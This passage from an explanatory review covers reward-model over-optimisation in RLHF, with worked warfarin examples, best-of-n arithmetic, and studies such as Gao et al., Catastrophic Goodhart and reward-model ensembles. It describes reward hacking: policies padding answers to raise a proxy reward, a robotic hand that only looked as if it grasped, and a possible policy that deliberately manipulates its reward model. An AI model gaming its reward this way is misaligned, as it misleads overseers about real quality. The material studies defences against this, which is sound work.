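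They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on everyday questions and writing tasks, using GRPO with PrefBERT as the reward and four answers per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same policy with three other rewards. ROUGE-L measures the overlap in wording with the reference answer, BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, and GRM is a reward model 20 times PrefBERT's size, trained on preference pairs. They also trained a policy to imitate the reference answers. GPT-4 rated the policies' answers from 1 to 5, and people rated the answers to 150 of the prompts.

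| Policy | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO with GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Imitation | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| Untrained model, 72 billion parameters | 4.13 | 3.61 | 220 |

GPT-4 found no clear difference in quality between answers from the policies trained with PrefBERT and GRM, but human raters did. GRM's reward rose with answer length, and after 60 steps its policy was writing answers of up to the maximum of 1,024 tokens. The human raters found these answers padded, whereas GPT-4, like many judges, tends to favour long answers.

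PrefBERT's lead in the human ratings is less certain than the table suggests. Its overall average of 3.36 is lower than its average on any of the three sets of prompts (3.5 to 3.6), which is impossible if the overall figure covers the same ratings. The raters, whom the paper calls experts, were four of its authors. Imitation was also at a disadvantage because many of the reference answers were casual Reddit posts. Li and colleagues say imitation remains valuable where good human-written answers exist.

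PrefBERT also needs a reference answer to compare each generated answer with. Using it on medical questions would require physicians to write a reference answer to every training question, which is the work that grading was supposed to avoid.

### Clinicians and counsellors

The questions in the PrefBERT experiment did not require specialist knowledge. Papers in medicine and counselling often describe a system as shaped by experts, but the experts may have written the training text, checked a sample or only rated the finished system. A model is trained on expert scores only if a specialist's score of a generated answer affects the reward or the loss.

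*PatientEase* (Nasimov, Abdusalomov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that rewrites rehabilitation instructions in plain language. It describes the system's last stage, which uses PPO, as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the reward is a weighted sum of three automatic measures: the school grade needed to read the text, its similarity in meaning to the original, and the probability that the original implies it. A panel of language models rated the outputs in place of human judges, and the team used those ratings to build a lighter reward model. Clinicians and patient educators influenced the reward only indirectly, by reviewing small batches to check the automated scoring.

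Removing the reinforcement-learning stage raised the reading level from grade 5.9 to 7.6 and lowered the share of factually faithful rewrites from 92.1% to 85.1%. The reward measured something close to both results, so the stage would be expected to improve them. Human ratings are better evidence, and they fell from 4.6 out of 5 to below 4 without the stage. Physiotherapists, nurses and patients were among the raters of the full system's rewrites, but they rated them only after training had finished.

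Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, trained YuanChat, a Chinese system for emotional support, to imitate 104,897 replies that counsellors had given in real sessions. Eight clinical experts then scored its replies as a final test. One version averaged 1.28 on empathic attunement, compared with 0.33 for the model it was built from, and its scores were not statistically significantly different from those of professional counsellors. Imitation did well here because the examples came from trained professionals rather than from Reddit.

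The YuanChat team could have used the eight experts' scores to train the model with DPO or KTO. They would then have needed new scores, preferably from other experts, to find out whether the replies had improved. The paper notes that researchers have tried reinforcement learning from human feedback for empathy, but that it usually requires costly feedback and careful reward design.

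## When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

In the PrefBERT experiment, the policy trained with GRM earned more reward by padding its answers, and people liked those answers less than the untrained model's. Over-optimisation means that further training raises the proxy reward (the reward used in training) while the quality it is meant to measure falls. If the reward rises by 3 points and the physician's score by 1, the reward overstates progress, but this isn't over-optimisation because the answers are still getting better.

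The reward can differ from an answer's real quality for two reasons. The reward model may not predict the physician's score correctly, and the physician's score may not reflect how well the answer would serve the patient. For example, if physicians consistently overrate reassuring answers, a reward model that predicts their scores perfectly will train the policy to reassure people too much. The reward and the physicians' scores will both rise while patients get worse advice. This section covers prediction errors, and a later one covers flaws in the experts' judgement.

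Over-optimisation also differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted reward model predicts the scores in its training data well but does badly on new answers of the same kind, so a test on held-out answers reveals the problem. A reward model that passes this test can still mislead training, because the held-out answers came from the starting model and the policy soon writes different ones. Random noise in the experts' scores makes the reward model less accurate, but random errors alone slow the improvement rather than reverse it.

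### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling shows why a higher reward can stop meaning a better answer. Suppose the physician would score the policy's answers 5.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's predictions contain random errors with the same standard deviation.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Predicted score of the pick | Physician's score | Chance that a dangerous answer is among the draws | Physician's score if dangerous answers always win |
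|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 8% | 5.9 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 28% | 5.4 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 73% | 3.4 |

The third and fourth columns cover the case with random errors only. An answer can get a high prediction because it is good or because the error happens to be in its favour, so choosing the highest prediction selects for both. With 64 draws, the predicted gain is 3.3 points and the real gain is 1.7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors that are independent of quality when both follow a bell curve:

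expected quality = average quality + (reward − average reward) × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

The two variances are equal here, so half of the predicted gain is real. This fraction is always positive, so under this rule a higher reward always means a better answer on average, however far the improvement falls short of the prediction.

For the last two columns, suppose that 2% of the answers resemble D, the dangerous one. The physician would give these answers a 2, but the reward model was trained on no dangerous answers and ranks them above all others. With four draws, a dangerous answer seldom comes up, and the program's picks are better than a single draw. With 64, there is usually at least one, and the program picks it. The reward of the pick still rises with every extra draw, but the physician's score falls to 3.4.

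Reinforcement learning makes the same kind of selection by changing the weights. Rewarding answers like D makes them more common in the next batch, and the policy can move on to answers that the starting model would almost never have written. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If the longer answers in the reward model's training data were always better, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Training then pushes the policy past the point where extra length helps, and the reward model has no training examples there to correct it.

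The divergences in the table come from a formula:

KL divergence of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1) / n

Let q be the share of the starting model's answers that a given answer beats. Keeping the best of n draws multiplies that answer's probability by n × q^(n − 1). With four draws, the best answer becomes four times as likely and a median answer half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the formula. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. For the four warfarin answers, best-of-4 has a true divergence of 0.52, less than the formula's 0.64, because the same answer often comes up more than once.

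### The gold reward model

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of answers at many points during training, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold reward as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

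The gold reward first rose and then fell. Two curves fitted it well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Both curves start at 0 at the starting policy. The coefficient α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold reward would peak at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 draws. It would return to 0 at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

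Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. Their reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, α stayed almost the same at every size while β shrank smoothly, so a larger reward model delayed and softened the decline without speeding up the early gains. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

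A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. A developer can therefore use KL divergence to compare runs of one method but not to compare the two methods.

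One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n picked with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Answers drawn | Answer picked | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
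| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls, while the gold reward goes up and down. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The last row also shows a limit of the method, because the gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, not whether the gold model is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's labels can also fail to reflect what people intend. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

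They attribute most of the decline to unfamiliar answers. Random error can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but by the rule above it can't make the gold reward fall. Their policy was not capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model, and they warn that the curves may not hold for one that is.

### How much data supports how much training

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the greatest improvement that any policy can achieve grows roughly as

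√(the smaller of log M and K)

The argument treats training as choosing an answer from a list. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they give no information about the quality of any other answer. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average, so even a perfect use of the data can't be expected to do better. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises this limit by only about 41%. The divergence a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, training still changes the policy, but the data don't show which changes would improve it. The theory predicts where the limit is, but how far quality falls after reaching it depends on the reward model's particular errors.

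Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, while √M explained 80.3% and M 57.1%. The square root of log M fitted significantly better than log M for the larger proxies when the labels were clean. The trend persisted when a third of the labels were wrong, though every fit was a little looser. The experiment firmly establishes that returns to more data diminish very quickly. It used no human preferences and trained no policies. Besides best-of-n, the researchers tested reweighting existing answers with the exact formula from the previous section.

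### DPO without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell with all three methods. When β allowed a large divergence, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. It had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain why it began to decline then.

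Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about as well, so these data aren't enough to choose between the two. IPO, which widens the gap between the two answers in each pair only up to a fixed target, was the least prone to over-optimisation. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't remove the decline in win rate.

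This happens because DPO, as noted in the previous section, can make both answers in a pair less likely and shift the probability to answers no physician has read. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference in an artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Model size matters more here than it did for Gao and colleagues' policies. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly did at all. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares the two findings and notes that the earlier one rests on only two policy sizes. They don't necessarily conflict, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in the earlier experiment. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era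 of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimisation persists across reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among finished answers.

### When the KL penalty fails

The standard defence is to penalise divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, policies had the same gold reward whatever the size of the penalty, although penalised policies had a higher proxy reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

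Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Their result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. Suppose a mistake in the reward model gives a reward of 1,000 to one in a million of the starting model's answers. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of 0.08. If one answer in ten billion gets a reward of 100,000, the policy can gain the same 10 points by writing such answers 0.01% of the time, at a divergence of 0.001. The reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards 0. Nearly all the answers are then the same as before training, so their quality hasn't improved.

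This trick requires far too much divergence when errors are light-tailed. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a reward of 1,000 would be so rare that a model would need a divergence of about 5,000 to write it 1% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the answers better without limit.

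They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. When one of these, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the rewards roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search for token sequences with extreme rewards also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 0.026 to the average reward at a divergence of 13. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, though no search can cover every possible text, and future reward models may differ.

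Even when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, a higher reward can mean a worse answer if the errors depend on the answer's quality. In the best-of-n example, no error was enormous, but the reward model overrated the worst answers, and the physician's score collapsed. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models appear light-tailed. A developer can check the size of the errors from the rewards alone, but needs expert scores to find out whether they fall on bad answers.

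### Caps on the reward

A cap rules out heavy tails by limiting the reward that any answer can receive. This is harmless if no answer deserves more than the cap, as with a physician's scale that ends at 10, but it is a problem when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program. If the developer clips its rewards, the program gets the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

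A cap on the reward has to apply to each answer separately. With heavy-tailed errors, capping only the policy's average reward leaves every near-optimal policy about as good as the starting model, because a few extremely overrated answers are enough to raise the average to the cap. Rewards from a Bradley–Terry model have no built-in maximum, so the developer has to choose the cap. If it is too low, good and excellent answers get the same reward and GRPO can't learn to prefer the excellent ones. A cap of 10 also doesn't lower the reward of a dangerous answer that the reward model scores at 9.

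### Ensembles of reward models

Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the models' rewards. Suppose three reward models give answer A rewards of 8, 7 and 7, and give the dangerous answer D rewards of 20, 2 and 2.

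| Combined reward | A | D | Answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.3 | 8.0 | D |
| Lowest | 7.0 | 2.0 | A |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 7.2 | −28.0 | A |

Averaging the models' rewards fails because one badly mistaken model can outweigh the others. Taking the lowest reward works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but it can give a good answer too low a reward if one model underrates it. The developer has to choose the weight of the variance penalty, but Coste and colleagues found that many values worked.

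"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five proxy models, with 25% of the training pairs deliberately mislabelled to imitate disagreement between human annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, selecting by the lowest of the five rewards, or by their average minus a penalty for variance, led to no over-optimisation, while selecting by the average alone led to some when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

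These methods depend on the reward models making different mistakes. Coste and colleagues' five proxies shared a pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs, but some reward hacking remained because every member made similar errors. If all three models in the table had given D a 20, combining their rewards could not have exposed the mistake. If the gold model also overrated D, the researchers would not see the problem, so Coste and colleagues' nearly complete success may not carry over to human judges.

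Ensembles also require extra memory and computing. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) discusses this problem and explores how to estimate a single reward model's uncertainty instead.

### Stopping in time

The simplest defence is to stop training when the expert score peaks. The reward is still rising at that point, so the expert has to score new answers during training to detect the peak. Ye and Benton, whose expert was a stronger language model, checked every 50 to 100 training steps and went back to the previous saved policy once the expert score began to fall. The decline began within a few hundred steps, but its timing could vary greatly between runs, so a developer can't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run. They also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, which makes regular checks more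 important.

The checks also have to include enough answers. Ye and Benton scored 100 at a time in some of their experiments. If a physician's scores have a standard deviation of 2.2, as they did for the four warfarin answers, the average of 100 scores has a typical error of 0.22, and the difference between two such averages has a typical error of 0.31. A fall of less than about 0.6 points could then be chance. A developer who reacts to every dip will therefore stop training too soon, but some quality will be lost while waiting for clear evidence.

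For best-of-n, stopping early means drawing fewer answers. Rho and Lee generate candidates in small batches and stop once one passes the threshold for an acceptable answer. This leaves fewer chances for an overrated answer to appear, but the reward model also determines which answers pass, so its errors can still let a bad one through.

Stopping training at the best point doesn't make up for a poor reward model. When Ye and Benton trained against an untuned judge and kept the best policy from before the decline, the short-story model achieved 8% of the improvement that direct training on expert scores had produced, and the model that planned alignment experiments achieved 39%.

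## Returning to the experts during training

Stopping early keeps the policy from getting worse but gives up any improvement that was still possible. A developer who wants further improvement has to show the physician the policy's current answers and correct the reward model with her new judgements.

### Why scores go stale

The physician's four scores are for answers that the starting model wrote. Once training has made D rare, most of the policy's answers are variations on A, and the reward model has to rank them. Scores that trained it to rank A above D are little help in choosing between two answers that both warn of bleeding and suggest paracetamol. The policy may also have started doing something that none of the scored answers did, such as ending every answer with a paragraph of sympathy.

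*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a larger set of old scores doesn't solve this. A reward model can only approximate an expert's judgement, and the approximation that best fits the starting model's answers is generally not the one that best fits later answers. Even with unlimited comparisons between old answers, the reward model would make avoidable errors on new ones.

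Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write:

weight = (winner's new probability / its old probability) × (loser's new probability / its old probability)

In the β = 2 solution for the warfarin question, A rose from 0.25 to 0.56, while B fell to 0.21 and D to 0.03. The pair A and B then has a weight of about 1.8, and the pair B and D about 0.09, so the reward model is trained much more on the difference between A and B, which still matters, than on the difference between B and D.

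Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a gold reward model in place of people. Without any new judgements, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The weights probably contributed little to this gain. Extreme weights make training erratic, so the researchers raised each one to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.01. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also provides no information about the physician's opinion of the sympathetic paragraph if she has never read one.

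### The update loop

The alternative is to keep collecting judgements. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual cycle, which developers have used for the Claude and Llama models. They fit a reward model to the judgements so far, train the policy against it, have people judge the new policy's answers, and start again. Ye and Benton add regular checks, so that the expert's own scores determine when to update:

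1. Train the policy against the proxy reward for a fixed number of steps.
2. Have the expert judge a small sample of the new answers.
3. If the expert's scores haven't fallen, go back to step 1.
4. If they have fallen, stop, collect new judgements, update the proxy and then continue.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of a similar cycle without the checks. A gold reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round, and the policy had 410 million parameters. Training each new reward model on the judgements from every round so far worked best. The developer has already paid for the old judgements, so reusing them only adds computing time. Fresh judgements also help without more data, since a reward model trained only on the latest round's judgements did much better than the first one.

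Starting each round from the original model was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round kept that round's faults, and those that had over-optimised badly seldom recovered. Gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

### Stories and experiment plans

Ye and Benton asked how few expert judgements such a loop needs. In one of their two tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy was a judge built from the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert. This imitates the situation of a developer whose experts know more than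 any affordable judge.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score after direct training on expert scores − starting score)

Direct training raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The unaided proxy's 8% and 39%, from the end of the last section, therefore correspond to gains of about 3 and 7 points. The 100% mark depends partly on judgement, because direct training eventually made the policy write much the same thing every time, and the researchers decided by hand where to cut the training off.

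The researchers first tried to improve the proxy by changing only its prompt. The expert model compared its grades for ten outputs with the proxy's and wrote a rubric to bring the two closer. They generated 20 rubrics for stories and 10 for plans, then averaged the grades from the three that agreed best with the expert. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 judgements, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Most of those judgements were used to compare rubrics and check for over-optimisation, and updates after the first added little. For plans, rubrics recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer judgements, which is no better than the unaided proxy. Putting examples of the expert's grading in the prompt mostly failed too, though it reached about 35% for stories when every topic had its own examples.

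Changing the proxy's weights worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned it to reproduce the expert's whole response, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score itself. They then repeated this at fixed intervals with judgements of the policy's latest outputs.

| Task | Judgements at the start | New judgements per update | Training steps between updates | Gap recovered |
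|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, the largest run needed 3 times fewer judgements than direct training, and the smallest up to 20 times fewer. For plans, fine-tuning closed the whole gap with 10 times fewer judgements. The two smaller story runs fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which different settings might prevent. The first batch has to be fairly large, because fine-tuning the story proxy on only a few judgements made it agree with the expert less than before.

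Ye and Benton also used the story proxies from each round of fine-tuning to train a new policy from the beginning. The proxies from the second and third rounds closed the gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the starting model's stories, didn't. Unlike the first, the later proxies stayed accurate after several hundred steps of training. A test on the starting model's stories would have missed this difference, because all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like those.

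### Scores against written reasons

The fine-tuned proxies learned from the expert's reasons as well as its scores. To see how much the reasons mattered, Ye and Benton trained another story proxy on the scores alone, using regression and as much data as in the largest run. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but the agreement quickly collapsed again. The smallest run with written reasons was far less prone to over-optimisation, although it started with 3,000 judgements instead of 20,000.

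The researchers also tried keeping the critique and dropping the score. The proxy read the expert's critique of a story and wrote its own assessment. The researchers threw out any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to write the remaining ones without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as the same method with the scores included.

The warfarin example suggests why reasons might help so much. From a score of 2, the proxy can learn that answer D is bad. If the physician also writes that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding with warfarin and that food doesn't prevent it, the proxy can give a low score to an answer that recommends naproxen, a similar painkiller, as well.

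However, the score-only proxy also produced a number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment before scoring. It may have failed because it never learned the expert's reasons or because it didn't reason while grading, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Wang and colleagues studied judges that pick the right answer for flawed reasons, and compared two ways of training judges. One group earned a reward for choosing the response that people preferred. The other earned a bonus if its main points also matched those in a human critique. After about 70 training steps, the judges with the bonus were consistently more accurate on new pairs. Because all the judges wrote out reasons, this result supports the view that the content of the feedback matters, though the comparison didn't measure the policies the judges might train.

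Human critiques are scarce, so Wang and colleagues trained a helper model to predict the reward where there was no human critique. As the judge's critiques changed during training, the helper became less accurate, just as a reward model does when the policy's answers change. They had to keep updating the helper alongside the judge.

The idea that comments teach a model more than preferences alone is not new. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* describes binary preferences as carrying little information and trains models on written feedback instead. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024) reports a related method that matched PPO on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

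### Can agreement predict progress?

To check whether a proxy is good enough before training against it, Ye and Benton calculate the correlation between its advantages and the expert's. They do this separately for the answers to each prompt, then average the correlations over prompts.

| Generated answer | Physician's score | Physician's advantage | Proxy's score | Proxy's advantage | Product of advantages |
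|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2.5 | 7 | +1 | +2.5 |
| B | 6 | +0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | +0.5 | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| D | 2 | −3.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The average product is 0.5. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, 2.18 and 0.71, gives a correlation of 0.32.

A positive correlation should mean progress, for the following reason. When training changes the probabilities of the answers, the expert's average score changes by

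change in expert score = sum of (change in probability × expert score)

Suppose that each training step changes an answer's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, with η as the size of the step:

change in probability ≈ η × probability × proxy advantage

Putting the second formula into the first gives

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (proxy advantage × expert score)

The proxy's advantages average zero, so subtracting the expert's average from every expert score doesn't affect the result. The change in the expert's average score is therefore η times the average product of the two advantages. With η at 0.1, A's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.275 and C's falls to 0.225. The physician's average score rises by 0.1 × 0.5, from 5.50 to 5.55, even though the proxy's scores don't reflect that D is dangerous.

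GRPO rescales the proxy's advantages, so the correlation is a better guide than the raw product when the developer trains with it.

The correlation was useful for choosing between proxies made in the same way. Story rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better policies. The correlation fell during training, and fell faster with proxies that were easier to exploit. But in later rounds of rubric training, the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive.

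Ye and Benton also used the actual weight updates to estimate how much the expert score changed at each step. The estimates were nearly always positive, even when the score was falling. Around step 560 of one run, the estimate was negative, but the actual fall was much larger. They suspect that quality improves gradually but can collapse suddenly when a policy starts to ramble, invent things or become incoherent.

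The derivation doesn't account for such a collapse. It treats each answer's probability as changing separately and only slightly, but all the answers depend on the same weights, so making one ornate story more likely can make hundreds of others more ornate. The correlation also describes only the answers the policy writes now, and measuring it well takes about 1,000 expert judgements.

### Which answers to send to the expert

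If expert time is limited, it seems wasteful to spend it on answers that the proxy already grades correctly. Ye and Benton compared three ways of choosing outputs for the expert's feedback from a pool of about 100:

- at random
- by variance, taking the outputs that received the most varied grades when the proxy scored each one ten times
- by disagreement, taking those for which the proxy's advantage was furthest from the expert's

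Neither targeted method produced a proxy that agreed with the expert better than the one produced by random choice. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more in agreement than the three methods' averages did. Choosing examples by disagreement also saves no scoring, because the expert has to score the whole pool first. The test covered only feedback that went into the proxy's prompt, which can hold five or ten examples, so it doesn't rule out a benefit when selection determines thousands of training examples.

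*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much the same when selection had a larger role, which was to choose the pairs for DPO while the policy kept writing new answers. Its active selection method took the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in the rewards implied by the policy. This method won no more comparisons than random selection and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. It helped the fragile Gemma-2B model in training for harmlessness. With random selection and one of the judges, that model's accuracy on general tests fell by 9.6 points on average because some runs collapsed, while with active selection it barely changed. The study tried only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. A wide gap may also mean that the policy already separates the two answers, in which case another label adds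 little.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a large benefit from a different rule. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and added 100 small networks to its reward model, each of which predicted the better answer in a pair. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the program requested a judgement on the pair for which the 100 predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The program skipped "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same, and selected "positive" and "Neutral.", because a judgement on that pair would give the reward model new information.

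Their method needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match an offline method trained on 200,000. Part of this gain came from continuously updating the policy and reward model on new answers, which did much better than the offline method even with random pairs. Choosing the pairs added a further gain. A reward model simulated the human choices and also judged the results. The paper's claim that one million judgements would be as effective as one billion comes from extending the fitted curves far beyond the data.

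These results don't settle whether selection is worthwhile, because the studies select different things by different rules. Asghari and colleagues give the best reason to try it, especially since extra computing costs little compared with a physician's time. Another approach changes what the policy writes. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracks which kinds of answer past comparisons have covered and gives the policy a bonus for writing other kinds.

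### What the judgements would cost in human time

Ye and Benton's experiments used no human experts, so their savings are measured in judgements, and the hours depend on how long each judgement takes. In the table, 5 minutes is a guess at the time needed to read 1,000 words and give a score, and 15 minutes allows for a written critique as well. The last column uses the 109 minutes that professionals took to review a finished piece of work in GDPval.

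| Judgements | Hours at 5 minutes | Hours at 15 minutes | Hours at 109 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (rubrics for stories) | 250 | 750 | 5,450 |
| 7,500 (3,000 at the start and three updates of 1,500) | 625 | 1,875 | 13,625 |
| 50,000 (20,000 at the start and three updates of 10,000) | 4,170 | 12,500 | 90,800 |

At 15 minutes each, 7,500 judgements would take one person nearly a year of full-time work. Collecting 100,000 for direct training would take more than 12 years. A few thousand judgements is realistic for a small team, since LMCA's raters produced more than 2,000. But at 109 minutes each, even 3,000 would take one professional almost three years.

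Written reasons seem worth the extra time. If they triple the time per judgement, 7,500 critiques take 1,875 hours, less than half the 4,170 hours needed for 50,000 scores without reasons. In the story experiment, the smaller set with reasons also produced the more robust proxy. But a busy physician's two-line comment may improve a proxy less than the long critiques that the expert models wrote, and nobody has measured the difference.

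The physicians' work also has to fit the training schedule. Each update of 1,500 judgements would take ten physicians about a week, during which the developer would have to pause training or continue with an outdated proxy. Checking 100 answers would take another 25 hours if the physicians wrote critiques, or about 8 if they gave only scores.

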